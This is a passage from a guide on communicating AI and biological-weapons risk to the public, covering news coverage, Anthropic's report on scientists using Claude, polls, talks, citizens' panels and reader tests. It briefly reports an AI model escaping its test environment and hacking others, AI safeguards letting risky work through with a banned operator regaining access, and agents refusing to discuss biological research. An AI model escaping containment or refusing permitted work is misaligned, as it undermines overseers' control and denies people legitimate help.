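The Times withheld the pathogen's name from the opening story at Relman's request, but elsewhere it described several ideas for attacks in enough detail to draw attention to them. Readers could have judged the story just as well from a sentence such as "The chatbot suggested ways to spread a dangerous agent."

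Retellings moved further from the evidence:

- Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) used the headline "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons". The present tense turned past tests by hired experts into something that chatbots are doing for the public now. Google had told the Times that its newest models no longer answered the more serious questions.
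- OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, treats the tests as "confirming the AI's role in enabling this harm". No harm had occurred in those tests.
- Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* kept the companies' reply in the subheading, which took only one extra line.

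Some scientists wanted the Times story to spread. *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter from the University of Virginia, wrote that it "will (and should) make the rounds". By August, *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) was using the story as evidence, opening an analysis of toxin attacks by citing it as having shown what chatbots can do. A writer who cites the story as evidence should review the transcripts' limits as well as their contents.

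### Two ways to structure an explainer

Jetelina's explainer has three parts: what we know, what we don't know, and what the field is doing about it. Uncertainty has its own section, so an editor can't remove it by cutting a clause. The structure also separates settled facts from questions that research could answer, such as how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in laboratory skill.

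The weakness is that everything under "What we know" sounds equally certain. Jetelina included the claim that people are trying to do harm, and the claim that viruses are typically either very lethal or very contagious. The second claim may reassure readers too much, because smallpox was both. A writer should be able to name the evidence for every sentence under that heading, and should move any sentence that lacks it.

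The "What is being done" section also needs care, because readers can mistake plans for existing protection. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), summarising a RAND report, called the risk "potentially catastrophic yet manageable", provided that governments, scientists and companies can develop appropriate safeguards. Without that condition, readers could take "manageable" to mean that those safeguards already exist. It is safer to divide the section into measures that already work, measures that exist but are untested, and proposals.

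Gounder used a question-and-answer format, which suits readers who arrive with one worry and lets a writer address a misunderstanding directly. "Did Anthropic catch a bioweapons program?" is a good question because many readers will have it after seeing the headlines. The answer came from Koblentz, who said it was impossible to determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. "Nobody outside can tell" would work well as the first line of the answer, since people who skim may remember the question and miss the rest.

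The writer of a question-and-answer page shapes the argument by choosing the questions. A page by Anthropic on biological risk includes the question "Don't experts know more about biology than AI models?", which the company can answer with evidence of how much its models know. A sceptic would more likely ask whether that knowledge helps anyone in a laboratory. Writers can avoid this problem by first collecting questions from several readers, including some who think the risk is exaggerated.

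The experiment with impact assessment cards gives some indirect evidence that headings matter, because the card's headings may have helped people write better emails. It didn't compare explainer structures, so it can't show whether Jetelina's or Gounder's works better. A writer with time to test both could ask a few readers of each version what is known, what is uncertain and whether anyone meant harm.

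### Who gains from the story

Anthropic's threat report makes the company look both powerful and responsible. In the conclusion, Anthropic argues that filters alone can't separate good biology from bad, so companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Anthropic already restricts some of its own models this way, and competitors with open models can't.

That is a reason to check the evidence, but not to dismiss it. The report also admits things that a pure advertisement would leave out, for example that the operator returned within days and that some work passed the safeguards. Statements that embarrass the speaker usually deserve extra weight, but these deserve slightly less of it because each failure of the filters also supports the case for vetting.

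Endorsements need similar scrutiny. The New York Times quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before its release and called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work. Weber's expertise is relevant, but a story should make clear whether a reviewer only read the report or also checked the records behind it.

Campaigners can cite a finding to support a policy that it doesn't test. US congressman Greg Casar, who wants a ban on "superintelligent" AI, said in Common Dreams that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". His point about voluntary action is sound, but Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made much the same point to Gounder's readers without describing the scientists' work as weapons.

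Scientists have interests too. A biosecurity researcher may find it easier to get grants when the threat looks urgent, and a team that designs viruses has reason to emphasise cures. Others want to protect their field from restrictions or from claims that machines will replace it. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* says that AI is not a replacement for virologists, which is probably right, but virologists also have an interest in saying so. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* presents a biologist's argument that private products should rarely need regulation in advance. The biologist is anonymous, so readers can't check whether a rule would affect that person's work or income.

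News organisations should also disclose their own interests. The Times told readers in its April story that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. The story also disclosed Relman's contract with an AI company and the MIT geneticist Kevin Esvelt's consulting for Anthropic and OpenAI. These links may explain why both scientists know the models well, so they are useful context even for readers who trust the scientists.

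A disclosure works best in the same sentence as the claim, where an editor is less likely to cut it. "Anthropic, which offers vetted access to its most capable models, said that such access was necessary" is better than a note at the end.

### Put the caveat inside the claim

Headlines about AI and bioweapons had a poor reputation well before 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* collected examples such as "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". The word "could" didn't help much, because people remember "horrifyingly easy". Another example, "Can chatbots help you build a bioweapon?", makes no claim that anyone could correct.

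Journalists often don't write their own headlines, so anyone who supplies a story to the press should supply a headline too. The main claim should include its most important limitation, because editors tend to cut from the end of a story and other outlets tend to copy the beginning.

For Anthropic's five cases, the headline could be:

**Scientists used Claude for research that could aid medicine or weapons, Anthropic says**

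The first paragraph could be:

Anthropic said in September 2026 that scientists in five cases had used its AI model, Claude, for research on viruses and toxins that could lead to treatments or to weapons. The company does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. It banned the accounts, but its safeguards had let much of the work through, and one operator soon regained access. Anthropic withheld the names and countries involved, so readers cannot check its account.

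An editor who keeps only the first two sentences loses the failure of the safeguards, but what remains is still accurate and doesn't suggest that Anthropic stopped the work in time. The first sentence is also fair by itself, because "could lead to treatments or to weapons" describes the research without accusing the scientists. If there is room for one more sentence, in a caption or a social media post, it should be this one:

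Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

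## Run public talks and deliberations

Public talks, unlike newspaper articles, let the speaker find out what the audience thinks and respond to it. Surveys give some idea of what to expect, but many combine AI's benefits for biology with its dangers, or put biological weapons in the same question as other threats.

### What people think before the talk

The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents expected AI to do more good over the next five years in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" than in any other area in the survey. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, contrasts this optimism with experts' warnings about engineered pandemics.

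The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the phrase joins two matters. Someone who remembers COVID-19 will probably think of faster vaccines and earlier warnings, and may never have considered that AI could help a person start an outbreak. People expected a similar benefit in healthcare, which fits this reading. The result therefore doesn't show that the public has considered misuse and dismissed it. Two questions would be clearer:

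- How much will AI help scientists prevent and treat infectious diseases?
- How much will AI help people who want to cause an outbreak?

A person can answer "a lot" to both questions. A speaker who asks them in an anonymous poll at the start will know whether to begin with the danger or with what AI adds to it.

Newer polls mention biological weapons, but most of their questions are about policy. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 1,007 likely US voters a series of choices (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

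| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation, or guardrails against extreme risks such as bioweapons | 8% | 78% |
| No regulation, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 17% | 63% |
| The same ban, or the same guardrails | 21% | 66% |

A campaigner could truthfully say that 63% of voters chose a ban, although only 21% did when guardrails were an option. The guardrails were also meant to stop AI from evading human control, so the 78% doesn't measure worry about bioweapons alone.

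Mentioning bioweapons didn't obviously increase support for regulation. In the same poll, 59% supported government tests for dangers that included bioweapons, while 65% supported a formal safety review whose description named no weapon. The two questions also described different policies and gave different arguments from critics, so the gap doesn't show that mentioning bioweapons reduced support.

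In an undated AI Policy Institute poll, *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, most voters were concerned about dual-use AI in medical research after hearing its benefits and risks. But most were also concerned about dual-use AI in filmmaking, so their answers may reflect general unease about AI.

The public already worries about AI misuse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question covered every kind of misuse, so we can't tell how many respondents were thinking of biology. Still, the result suggests that speakers can spend less time on whether anyone would misuse AI and more on how much difference AI would make.

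Polls on this subject also become outdated quickly. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, describes a newer poll by the research firm Public First, in which just over a third of 18,000 people in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't show that concern has risen, but the 2025 ranking may no longer hold.

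### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book event on whether AI will cause human extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected beforehand. The audience had 13 minutes for questions.

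*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates how much the audience changed its mind. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People had to choose one of seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%". With ranges this wide, the median can't rise by less than 20 points in the middle of the scale.

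The event had no comparison group, but something about the evening probably raised these people's answers. The change took place in about an hour, so outside news can't explain it, and chance is unlikely to explain why 29 answers rose and only 6 fell. The cause could have been the talk, the conversation, or a wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the change may not have lasted.

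The result also can't be extended to the general public. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a very similar question, their median answer was 5%, a tenth of this audience's starting point. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the least convinced were the most likely to skip the second, the average change in the whole audience was smaller than the measured one. Soares also had an interest in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study.

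Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event, so the talk may have affected how much they thought they had known.

Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but for a talk meant to inform, it could be a warning sign. Specialists who have studied AI risk for years still disagree enormously about the probability, so an hour's introduction should probably leave newcomers more knowledgeable but not much more certain of their estimates.

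### Counterarguments and answer boxes

A small set of online polls suggests how easily such answers change. In 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. AI Impacts describes the project as "small and scrappy" in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

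In the first round, each argument for worrying about AI had counterarguments below it. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. In rounds without counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Even if the arguments had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

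The rounds took place at different times and the organisers didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences may have contributed to the reversal. But it is large enough to matter to anyone planning a talk. A speaker who saves the counterarguments for question time, when many people are getting ready to leave, may get a very different result from one who presents them alongside the main case.

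The answer format also affected people's responses. People gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. With a slider, they changed their answers more often in both directions. Some of those changes were probably accidental, since it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

For AI and biology, the wrong answer box could hide everything of interest. The lowest option at Harvard was "under 5%". The middle half of the forecasters' answers about a major outbreak in 2028, from 0.005% to 1%, would all fall under that option. A talk on outbreaks needs finer choices at the bottom, for example:

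- under 0.01%
- 0.01% to 0.1%
- 0.1% to 1%
- 1% to 10%
- over 10%

These choices may themselves encourage low answers. No set of choices is neutral, so the organisers should use the same set before and after the talk and publish it with the results.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, presented as a reason to fear AI, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music. It ranked as the third most "compelling" of the eleven but the third worst at raising estimates. The main poll had only about 45 people per argument, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Still, if an irrelevant argument can rank that high, an audience finding a talk compelling is very weak evidence that they learned anything.

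The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates. One reader of the results pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, which was below the public's median of 11%, so people may have moved towards it. Similarly, if a speaker tells an audience that forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.3%, people who had imagined 5% would probably lower their estimates.

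### What advocates learn from testing messages

Campaigners test messages to find the ones that win support. A speaker can learn from the results what holds people's attention, but not what helps them understand.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for Seismic's campaign work. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children scored highest, weapons did modestly well, and existential risk came last. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people.

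This method is good at ranking messages because people can't rate them all as important. But it measures what people prefer, not what they later do. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to their own jobs with political action, which counts against the study's recommendation to use jobs to mobilise them.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that people resist messages about extinction because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The last reason should apply less to biology, because almost every adult has lived through a pandemic. But that experience may also lead people to assume wrongly that an AI-assisted outbreak would resemble COVID-19.

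The opinion research firm Engagious ran focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that moves from current problems to emerging ones, then to future catastrophes, and finally to regulation.

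In the first round, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Engagious replaced the warnings with this story and reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The effect of the incident is uncertain because the findings include no scores or participant numbers, and the script changed in other ways between the rounds. For example, it now included an acknowledgement that AI risk can sound like science fiction. Using the story this way is also a problem because it is evidence about AI systems that act on their own, but it made the whole list of future dangers more believable, including people using AI to cause catastrophic harm.

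A speaker on biology will feel the same temptation, because no known outbreak has involved AI. The speaker could easily use the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, or Anthropic's five cases, in place of such an outbreak. Both belong in a talk, provided the speaker explains what did not happen.

### Stories and scenarios

A scenario can show an audience how the steps of a risk connect, which is hard to do with a single probability. But it can also make the risk seem more likely than it is, as the stories about victims in medical studies can.

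Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, but an audience may find the detailed version more believable than the bare outline because it is easier to picture.

One remedy is to tell more than one story. In the invented example used earlier to explain expected harm, one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, so a speaker who describes only a successful attack is describing the rarest outcome. It would be fairer to also describe an attempt that fails in the laboratory and another that screening stops, and to give the estimated chance of success before and after the stories. The speaker can describe these outcomes without explaining the methods.

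Stories don't always persuade. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, a first-person message about an AI therapist did badly enough to lower the average for the mental health theme. They conclude that theme matters more than style, although they tested only three messages per theme.

Critics also worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI is causing now. The message tests don't show whether it does. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, one theme could rise only if another fell, whereas in real life people can worry about both. Engagious found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This suggests that speakers can interest an audience in safeguards without frightening it, but it doesn't show how fear would affect concern about jobs or children.

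Speakers on biological risks can often discuss measures that people can judge without first agreeing about AI. Earlier detection of outbreaks, for example, would help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

### When to inform and when to persuade

Advocates have a serious argument for persuasion. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and lobbyists largely decide it. They cite civil rights and climate change as issues that campaigns put on the political agenda. A scientist who explains both sides to a small audience may leave the decision to the best-funded lobby, and people could die as a result if the danger is grave.

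The case for informing an audience rather than persuading it is stronger when people disagree about how grave the danger is, as forecasters do about a major outbreak. Anyone who tries to persuade an audience that one estimate is right has to play down the others. The audience also has to weigh the benefits of safeguards against the medical research they could slow, which is hard to do well when afraid.

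The two aims lead to different choices of evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using vivid stories of present harm to raise AI's political importance, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner may find that acceptable, but someone who wants to inform must say how common the harm is.

Speakers can check whether they are trying to inform or persuade by asking how they would feel if the audience's estimates of the risk fell. If they would consider that a failure, they are trying to persuade. Open advocacy is legitimate, and an advocate can be an excellent speaker at a public event, but advertising a campaign meeting as a neutral briefing is dishonest. For a first public event on AI and biology, the better default is to inform and to include advocates from more than one side.

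### A panel chosen by lot

A citizens' panel gives randomly chosen people time to study a question before they answer it. It suits questions of value, such as how much delay to medical research is acceptable in return for safer AI tools. It is much less suitable for estimating the probability of an attack, because the panelists have no better evidence than the experts they listen to.

Organisers usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw the panel from those who accept so that it matches the population in age, sex, education and region. The panel can still over-represent worried people if they are keener to take part. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Suppose 10,000 people receive an invitation, and 6% of the very concerned accept but only 3% of everyone else. The volunteers would be 228 very concerned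 people and 186 others, so the very concerned would make up 55% of the pool. The reply form should therefore ask about concern, so that organisers can match the panel on that too. A panel of 40 would then include about 15 very concerned people instead of 22. Paying members and covering childcare also helps to recruit people who wouldn't give up a weekend out of interest in the subject alone.

The briefing comes next, and it has to be fair to people who have never thought about the question. A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 US adults on general AI rules is a good model. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side checked that the briefing was balanced and contained their strongest arguments. By contrast, Engagious says the optimistic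 script it tested against its safety message was full of weak arguments.

In the Maryland survey, 59% to 69% of respondents found the arguments against testing AI that makes important decisions about people convincing, and 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. For any opposing pair, at least 36% must have found both convincing (59 + 77 − 100). After reading both sides, 79% wanted a government test before such AI came into use. Campaigners on either side could say that most people found their argument convincing, so it is better to report the final choice as well. Respondents read the arguments on their own, so the survey doesn't show what they would have decided after talking to one another.

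Witnesses then give evidence and take questions. Witnesses on AI and biology might include a laboratory biologist, someone who tests AI models, a public health official, a company representative and a sceptic. Members should be able to request others, because organisers can slant a panel through their choice of witnesses even when each one is honest. Company witnesses are useful, but only 24% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had a lot of or some trust in AI company leaders. Every witness should state their employer and funding, and agree beforehand not to describe methods that could help an attacker, since a curious member may ask.

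Most of the deliberation happens in groups of six to eight, each with a facilitator who makes sure everyone speaks. Members should write down their views beforehand, as in an academic debate. Changing the groups between sessions exposes people to more views.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how to run these discussions. It reports nearly 6,000 discussions between AI agents that represented imaginary people. Agents influenced the final policy more if they wrote at greater length, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. AI agents aren't people, and an AI redrafted the policy after each speaker, which may explain the advantage of speaking late. Still, giving speakers equal time and changing their order are easy precautions to take with a human group.

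When agents wrote general policy statements, they agreed almost immediately and were all satisfied. They seriously disagreed only when they had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. A human panel could likewise divide £100 million among screening DNA orders, testing AI models, detecting outbreaks and stocking protective equipment. Members couldn't support everything, so they would have to explain what they would give up.

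Anthis and colleagues measure how close a member's budget is to the group's by adding up the differences, halving the total and subtracting the result from 100. If a member wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. Organisers can use this to see whether a compromise satisfied most members or left a few with almost nothing they wanted.

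AI could make such exercises cheaper. In another part of the study, 746 people tried discussing a budget themselves with four AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI. Most preferred to discuss it themselves. On average, having an agent speak for them closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. People also changed their views more in direct discussion than when an agent spoke for them, which matters if the aim is to learn. None of them deliberated with other humans, so the study can't show whether AI could replace a citizens' panel. An organiser who uses AI for a panel on biology should test it first, because 53 of the 6,000 agent discussions failed when models refused to discuss biological research.

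Finally, the panel drafts recommendations and votes in private. The published result should include the reasons, the votes and the minority's view, and whoever commissioned the panel should promise beforehand to reply to each recommendation. If 24 of 40 members support a rule, that is 60% of the panel, but even with perfect random selection, the 95% confidence interval for the wider population would run from about 45% to 75%. The members have also spent days studying the subject, so their votes show what people might think after learning more about it rather than current public opinion.

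A recommendation from an invented panel could read:

Twenty-nine of the 40 members wanted the law to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen every order. Their main reason was that screening would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Eight members opposed the rule because small laboratories might face higher costs and longer delays, and three did not vote. The panel did not estimate how likely an attack is.

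## Test whether the material informs or misleads

Most readers, unlike members of a citizens' panel, can't ask questions when a briefing confuses them, so writers have to find the confusion before they publish. This is hard to do alone because writers already know what they meant. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review of research, describes a medicine leaflet that showed a pregnant woman inside a red circle with a slash. Some readers understood that pregnant women should avoid the medicine, but others thought it was a contraceptive.

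As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of different ways to present a risk from AI and biology. The nearest studies cover AI risk in general. Trippenbach and colleagues included messages about weapons of mass destruction but asked only which messages people found compelling. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) compared two presentations of AI's risks among 140 Americans, who each used one. Of those who used the new presentation, 53% thought it covered risks, benefits and safeguards comprehensively, compared with 32% for the other. These ratings don't show what participants learned.

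### Five outcomes to measure separately

Suppose a short text reports the forecasts of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, with a sentence on the evidence and another on safeguards. The median forecast was a 0.3% chance, or 0.7% if a new trial found fivefold uplift.

| Outcome | Question for readers | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the claim | What did the forecasters say? Use your own words. | The event, the year and the condition |
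| Size | What chance did the typical forecaster give if the trial found that AI helped? | 0.7%, or a range that contains it |
| Strength of evidence | What is the estimate based on? | Mostly judgement, with almost no past cases to count |
| Trust | How far do you trust this account, from 1 to 7? | No right answer, so compare versions |
| Action | Name one thing that could lower the risk. Who would have to do it? | For example, sellers of synthetic DNA could screen orders |

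A reader can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, someone may remember the 0.7% figure but wrongly believe that scientists measured it. The action question matters because people sometimes ignore a frightening message that doesn't tell them what anyone can do about the danger.

Readers' ratings of a text are a poor substitute for these questions. Researchers still dispute whether the messages people rate as persuasive are the ones that change minds, according to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Ratings of clarity call for the same caution, because a reader can find a text clear and still misunderstand it.

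The questions should come from the original study, because questions based on the draft can't reveal what the draft left out. People can understand a one-sided text and still come away with a one-sided view. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave briefing packs to people in the United States and tested their reading comprehension. One pack contained only warnings about catastrophic AI risks. The 97 readers of that pack who were included in the analysis had all scored at least seven out of nine, so they had understood it well. They came away less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

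Hou and colleagues excluded everyone who scored below seven. This was reasonable for testing whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions (it made little or no difference), but it removed 38 of 200 people from one group and only 9 of 200 from another. A test of whether material informs needs to keep the people who misunderstood it, because they are the most important result.

### A rise in concern can be right or wrong

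One reader of the text might have thought a major outbreak in 2028 was practically impossible, while another put the chance at 10%. If both accept the forecasters' 0.3%, the first becomes more worried and the second less. Average concern might not change, even though both have learned something.

A rise in concern is an improvement only if readers had underestimated the risk. The Harvard audience's median estimate rose after the talk, but there was no agreed figure to compare it with, so we can't tell whether it became more accurate. Campaigners avoid this problem by defining success as persuasion, as Engagious did in its dial tests. The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication, a US National Research Council panel, rejected the idea that risk communication succeeds when the audience accepts the sender's views.

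A better test is whether concern depends on the size of the risk. *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) proposes seven criteria, illustrated with messages about radon in homes. One is whether people facing a higher risk see it as greater or are readier to act. A writer can check this by giving three groups the same text about an imaginary country, except that the stated risk of an outbreak is 0.003% for one group, 0.3% for another and 30% for the third. If all three groups end up equally worried, the text frightens or soothes people regardless of the number. Worry should rise with the risk, though not necessarily in proportion, since an outbreak that killed 100,000 people would be terrible at any probability.

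Weinstein and Sandman also ask which kinds of failure a message produces, because some are more acceptable than others. A writer may decide that it is worse to leave readers complacent about an epidemic than too worried. This choice is defensible if the writer makes it openly and before seeing the results.

### A model from health chatbots

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested experimentally how warnings affect people who ask chatbots about their health. They preregistered their hypotheses and calculated that about 90 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. They recruited 540 US adults and excluded 40 who failed an attention check.

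A comparison group of 116 participants saw only the usual small disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first worked through cards that each explained a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. The four versions of the cards covered either general chatbot risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how chatbots produce such errors. Everyone then saw the same five scripted health conversations and answered questions about trust and their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot.

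| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Disclaimer only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use one | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust clearly fell, by just under half a standard deviation, and the health-specific cards reduced it more than the general ones did. The difference in confidence was not statistically significant. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear effect on either outcome. Many people wrote that they would be careful or check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

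The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred the chatbot whether or not they saw a warning.

With only the disclaimer, the people who knew least about chatbots trusted them most. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a correction. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much trust chatbots deserve, so it can't show that 2.73 is nearer the right level than 3.13. The result also comes from an exploratory analysis that measured knowledge with only two questions.

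Several features of this design would suit a test on AI and biology. Trust and confidence need separate questions, because only one of them changed in this study. Open questions can reveal mistakes that rating scales miss. One participant, for example, thought a card about privacy meant that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Recruiting people who know little about the subject would also help, since they may react differently from those who know more.

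Other features of the study need changing to test writing about AI and biology. The study measured trust in chatbots, which a warning might rightly reduce, but a writer also needs to know whether readers trust the text. The people with cards had to rate and reflect on each risk, while the comparison group skipped that stage, so some of the fall in trust may come from spending several minutes thinking about risks. A control group should read something of similar length.

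### A test with 600 readers

A small team could compare two versions of the outbreak text in six steps:

1. Write the versions. Version A says that the risk of a major outbreak "would more than double" if the trial found fivefold uplift. Version B gives both probabilities and the spread of forecasts.
2. Write a control text of the same length that defines a major outbreak and explains how researchers collect forecasts, without giving any estimate.
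3. Assign each reader to one of the three texts at random.
4. Fix one main outcome, the question about size. Readers choose from under 0.01%, 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and over 10%. The third answer is right.
5. Calculate each text's lean, which is the percentage of readers who answer too high minus the percentage who answer too low.
6. Publish the plan before recruiting anyone, including the rule for judging the result.

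To calculate the sample size, score each answer as +1 if it is too high, 0 if right and −1 if too low. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is:

readers per group = 2 × 7.85 × variance ÷ (difference to detect)²

The variance of these scores can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so it is at most 0.5 if half the readers are wrong. To detect a difference in lean of 20 percentage points (0.2), each group then needs about 200 readers (2 × 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.04 = 196). Recruiting 667 readers would leave 600 for the three groups if one in ten failed an attention check placed before the text. Zhou and colleagues paid $6 for an estimated half-hour. At that rate, a five-minute survey would cost $667 before the recruitment platform's fees.

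The rule could be that a version overstates the risk if its lean is at least +10 points and the whole 95% interval is above zero. It understates the risk if the lean is −10 or lower and the whole interval is below zero. Any other result shows no clear lean, which doesn't prove that the version is balanced. Here are some invented results, with 200 readers per group.

| | Too high | Right | Too low | Lean | 95% interval |
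|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control text | 70% | 20% | 10% | +60 | 51 to 69 |
| Version A | 65% | 25% | 10% | +55 | 46 to 64 |
| Version B | 15% | 75% | 10% | +5 | −2 to 12 |

By this rule, Version A overstates the risk. People in the control group, who saw no estimate, guessed slightly higher still, so Version A didn't create the error. But it omitted the baseline, so readers had to guess it. Version B has no clear lean, although a lean of up to 12 points remains possible.

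The plan should require a minimum share of correct answers, such as two thirds, as well as a rough balance between overestimates and underestimates. Otherwise, a text could pass even if 40% of readers answered too high and another 40% too low. A version can also convey the size of a risk accurately but exaggerate how certain it is, so the question about strength of evidence needs its own score.

The method works even when the source gives no number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, but that how much they increase the overall risk remains substantially uncertain. Readers of a summary could choose between "AI has greatly increased the risk", "AI has not increased the risk" and "AI can help with information, but nobody knows how much this changes the risk". The first answer counts as too high and the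 second as too low.

### What a test of this size can't show

Six hundred readers are enough to detect large differences in understanding but probably too few to detect differences in persuasion. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, analysed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The typical difference between two versions was a correlation of 0.10, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference that small takes 780 people across two groups, and the typical study had 161. If versions A and B produce similar levels of trust or concern among 400 readers, a real difference may still exist.

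One pair of texts also can't establish a general rule. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare relying on a single pair to studying how men and women differ by looking at one man and one woman. For 28 of the 30 choices, the version that usually did better could plausibly do worse in the next study. A writer can use the test to decide whether to publish A or B, but a researcher who wants to know whether baselines help in general needs to test many pairs.

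*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) shows how to test whether material misleads readers. The researchers took 30 real news stories that made treatments look better than the evidence justified and rewrote each without the exaggeration. Each of the three trials used ten stories about one type of study and had 300 participants, mostly patients. Every participant read one version of one story and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients.

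| Type of study in the news story | Original story | Rewritten story |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal research | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trial without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 |
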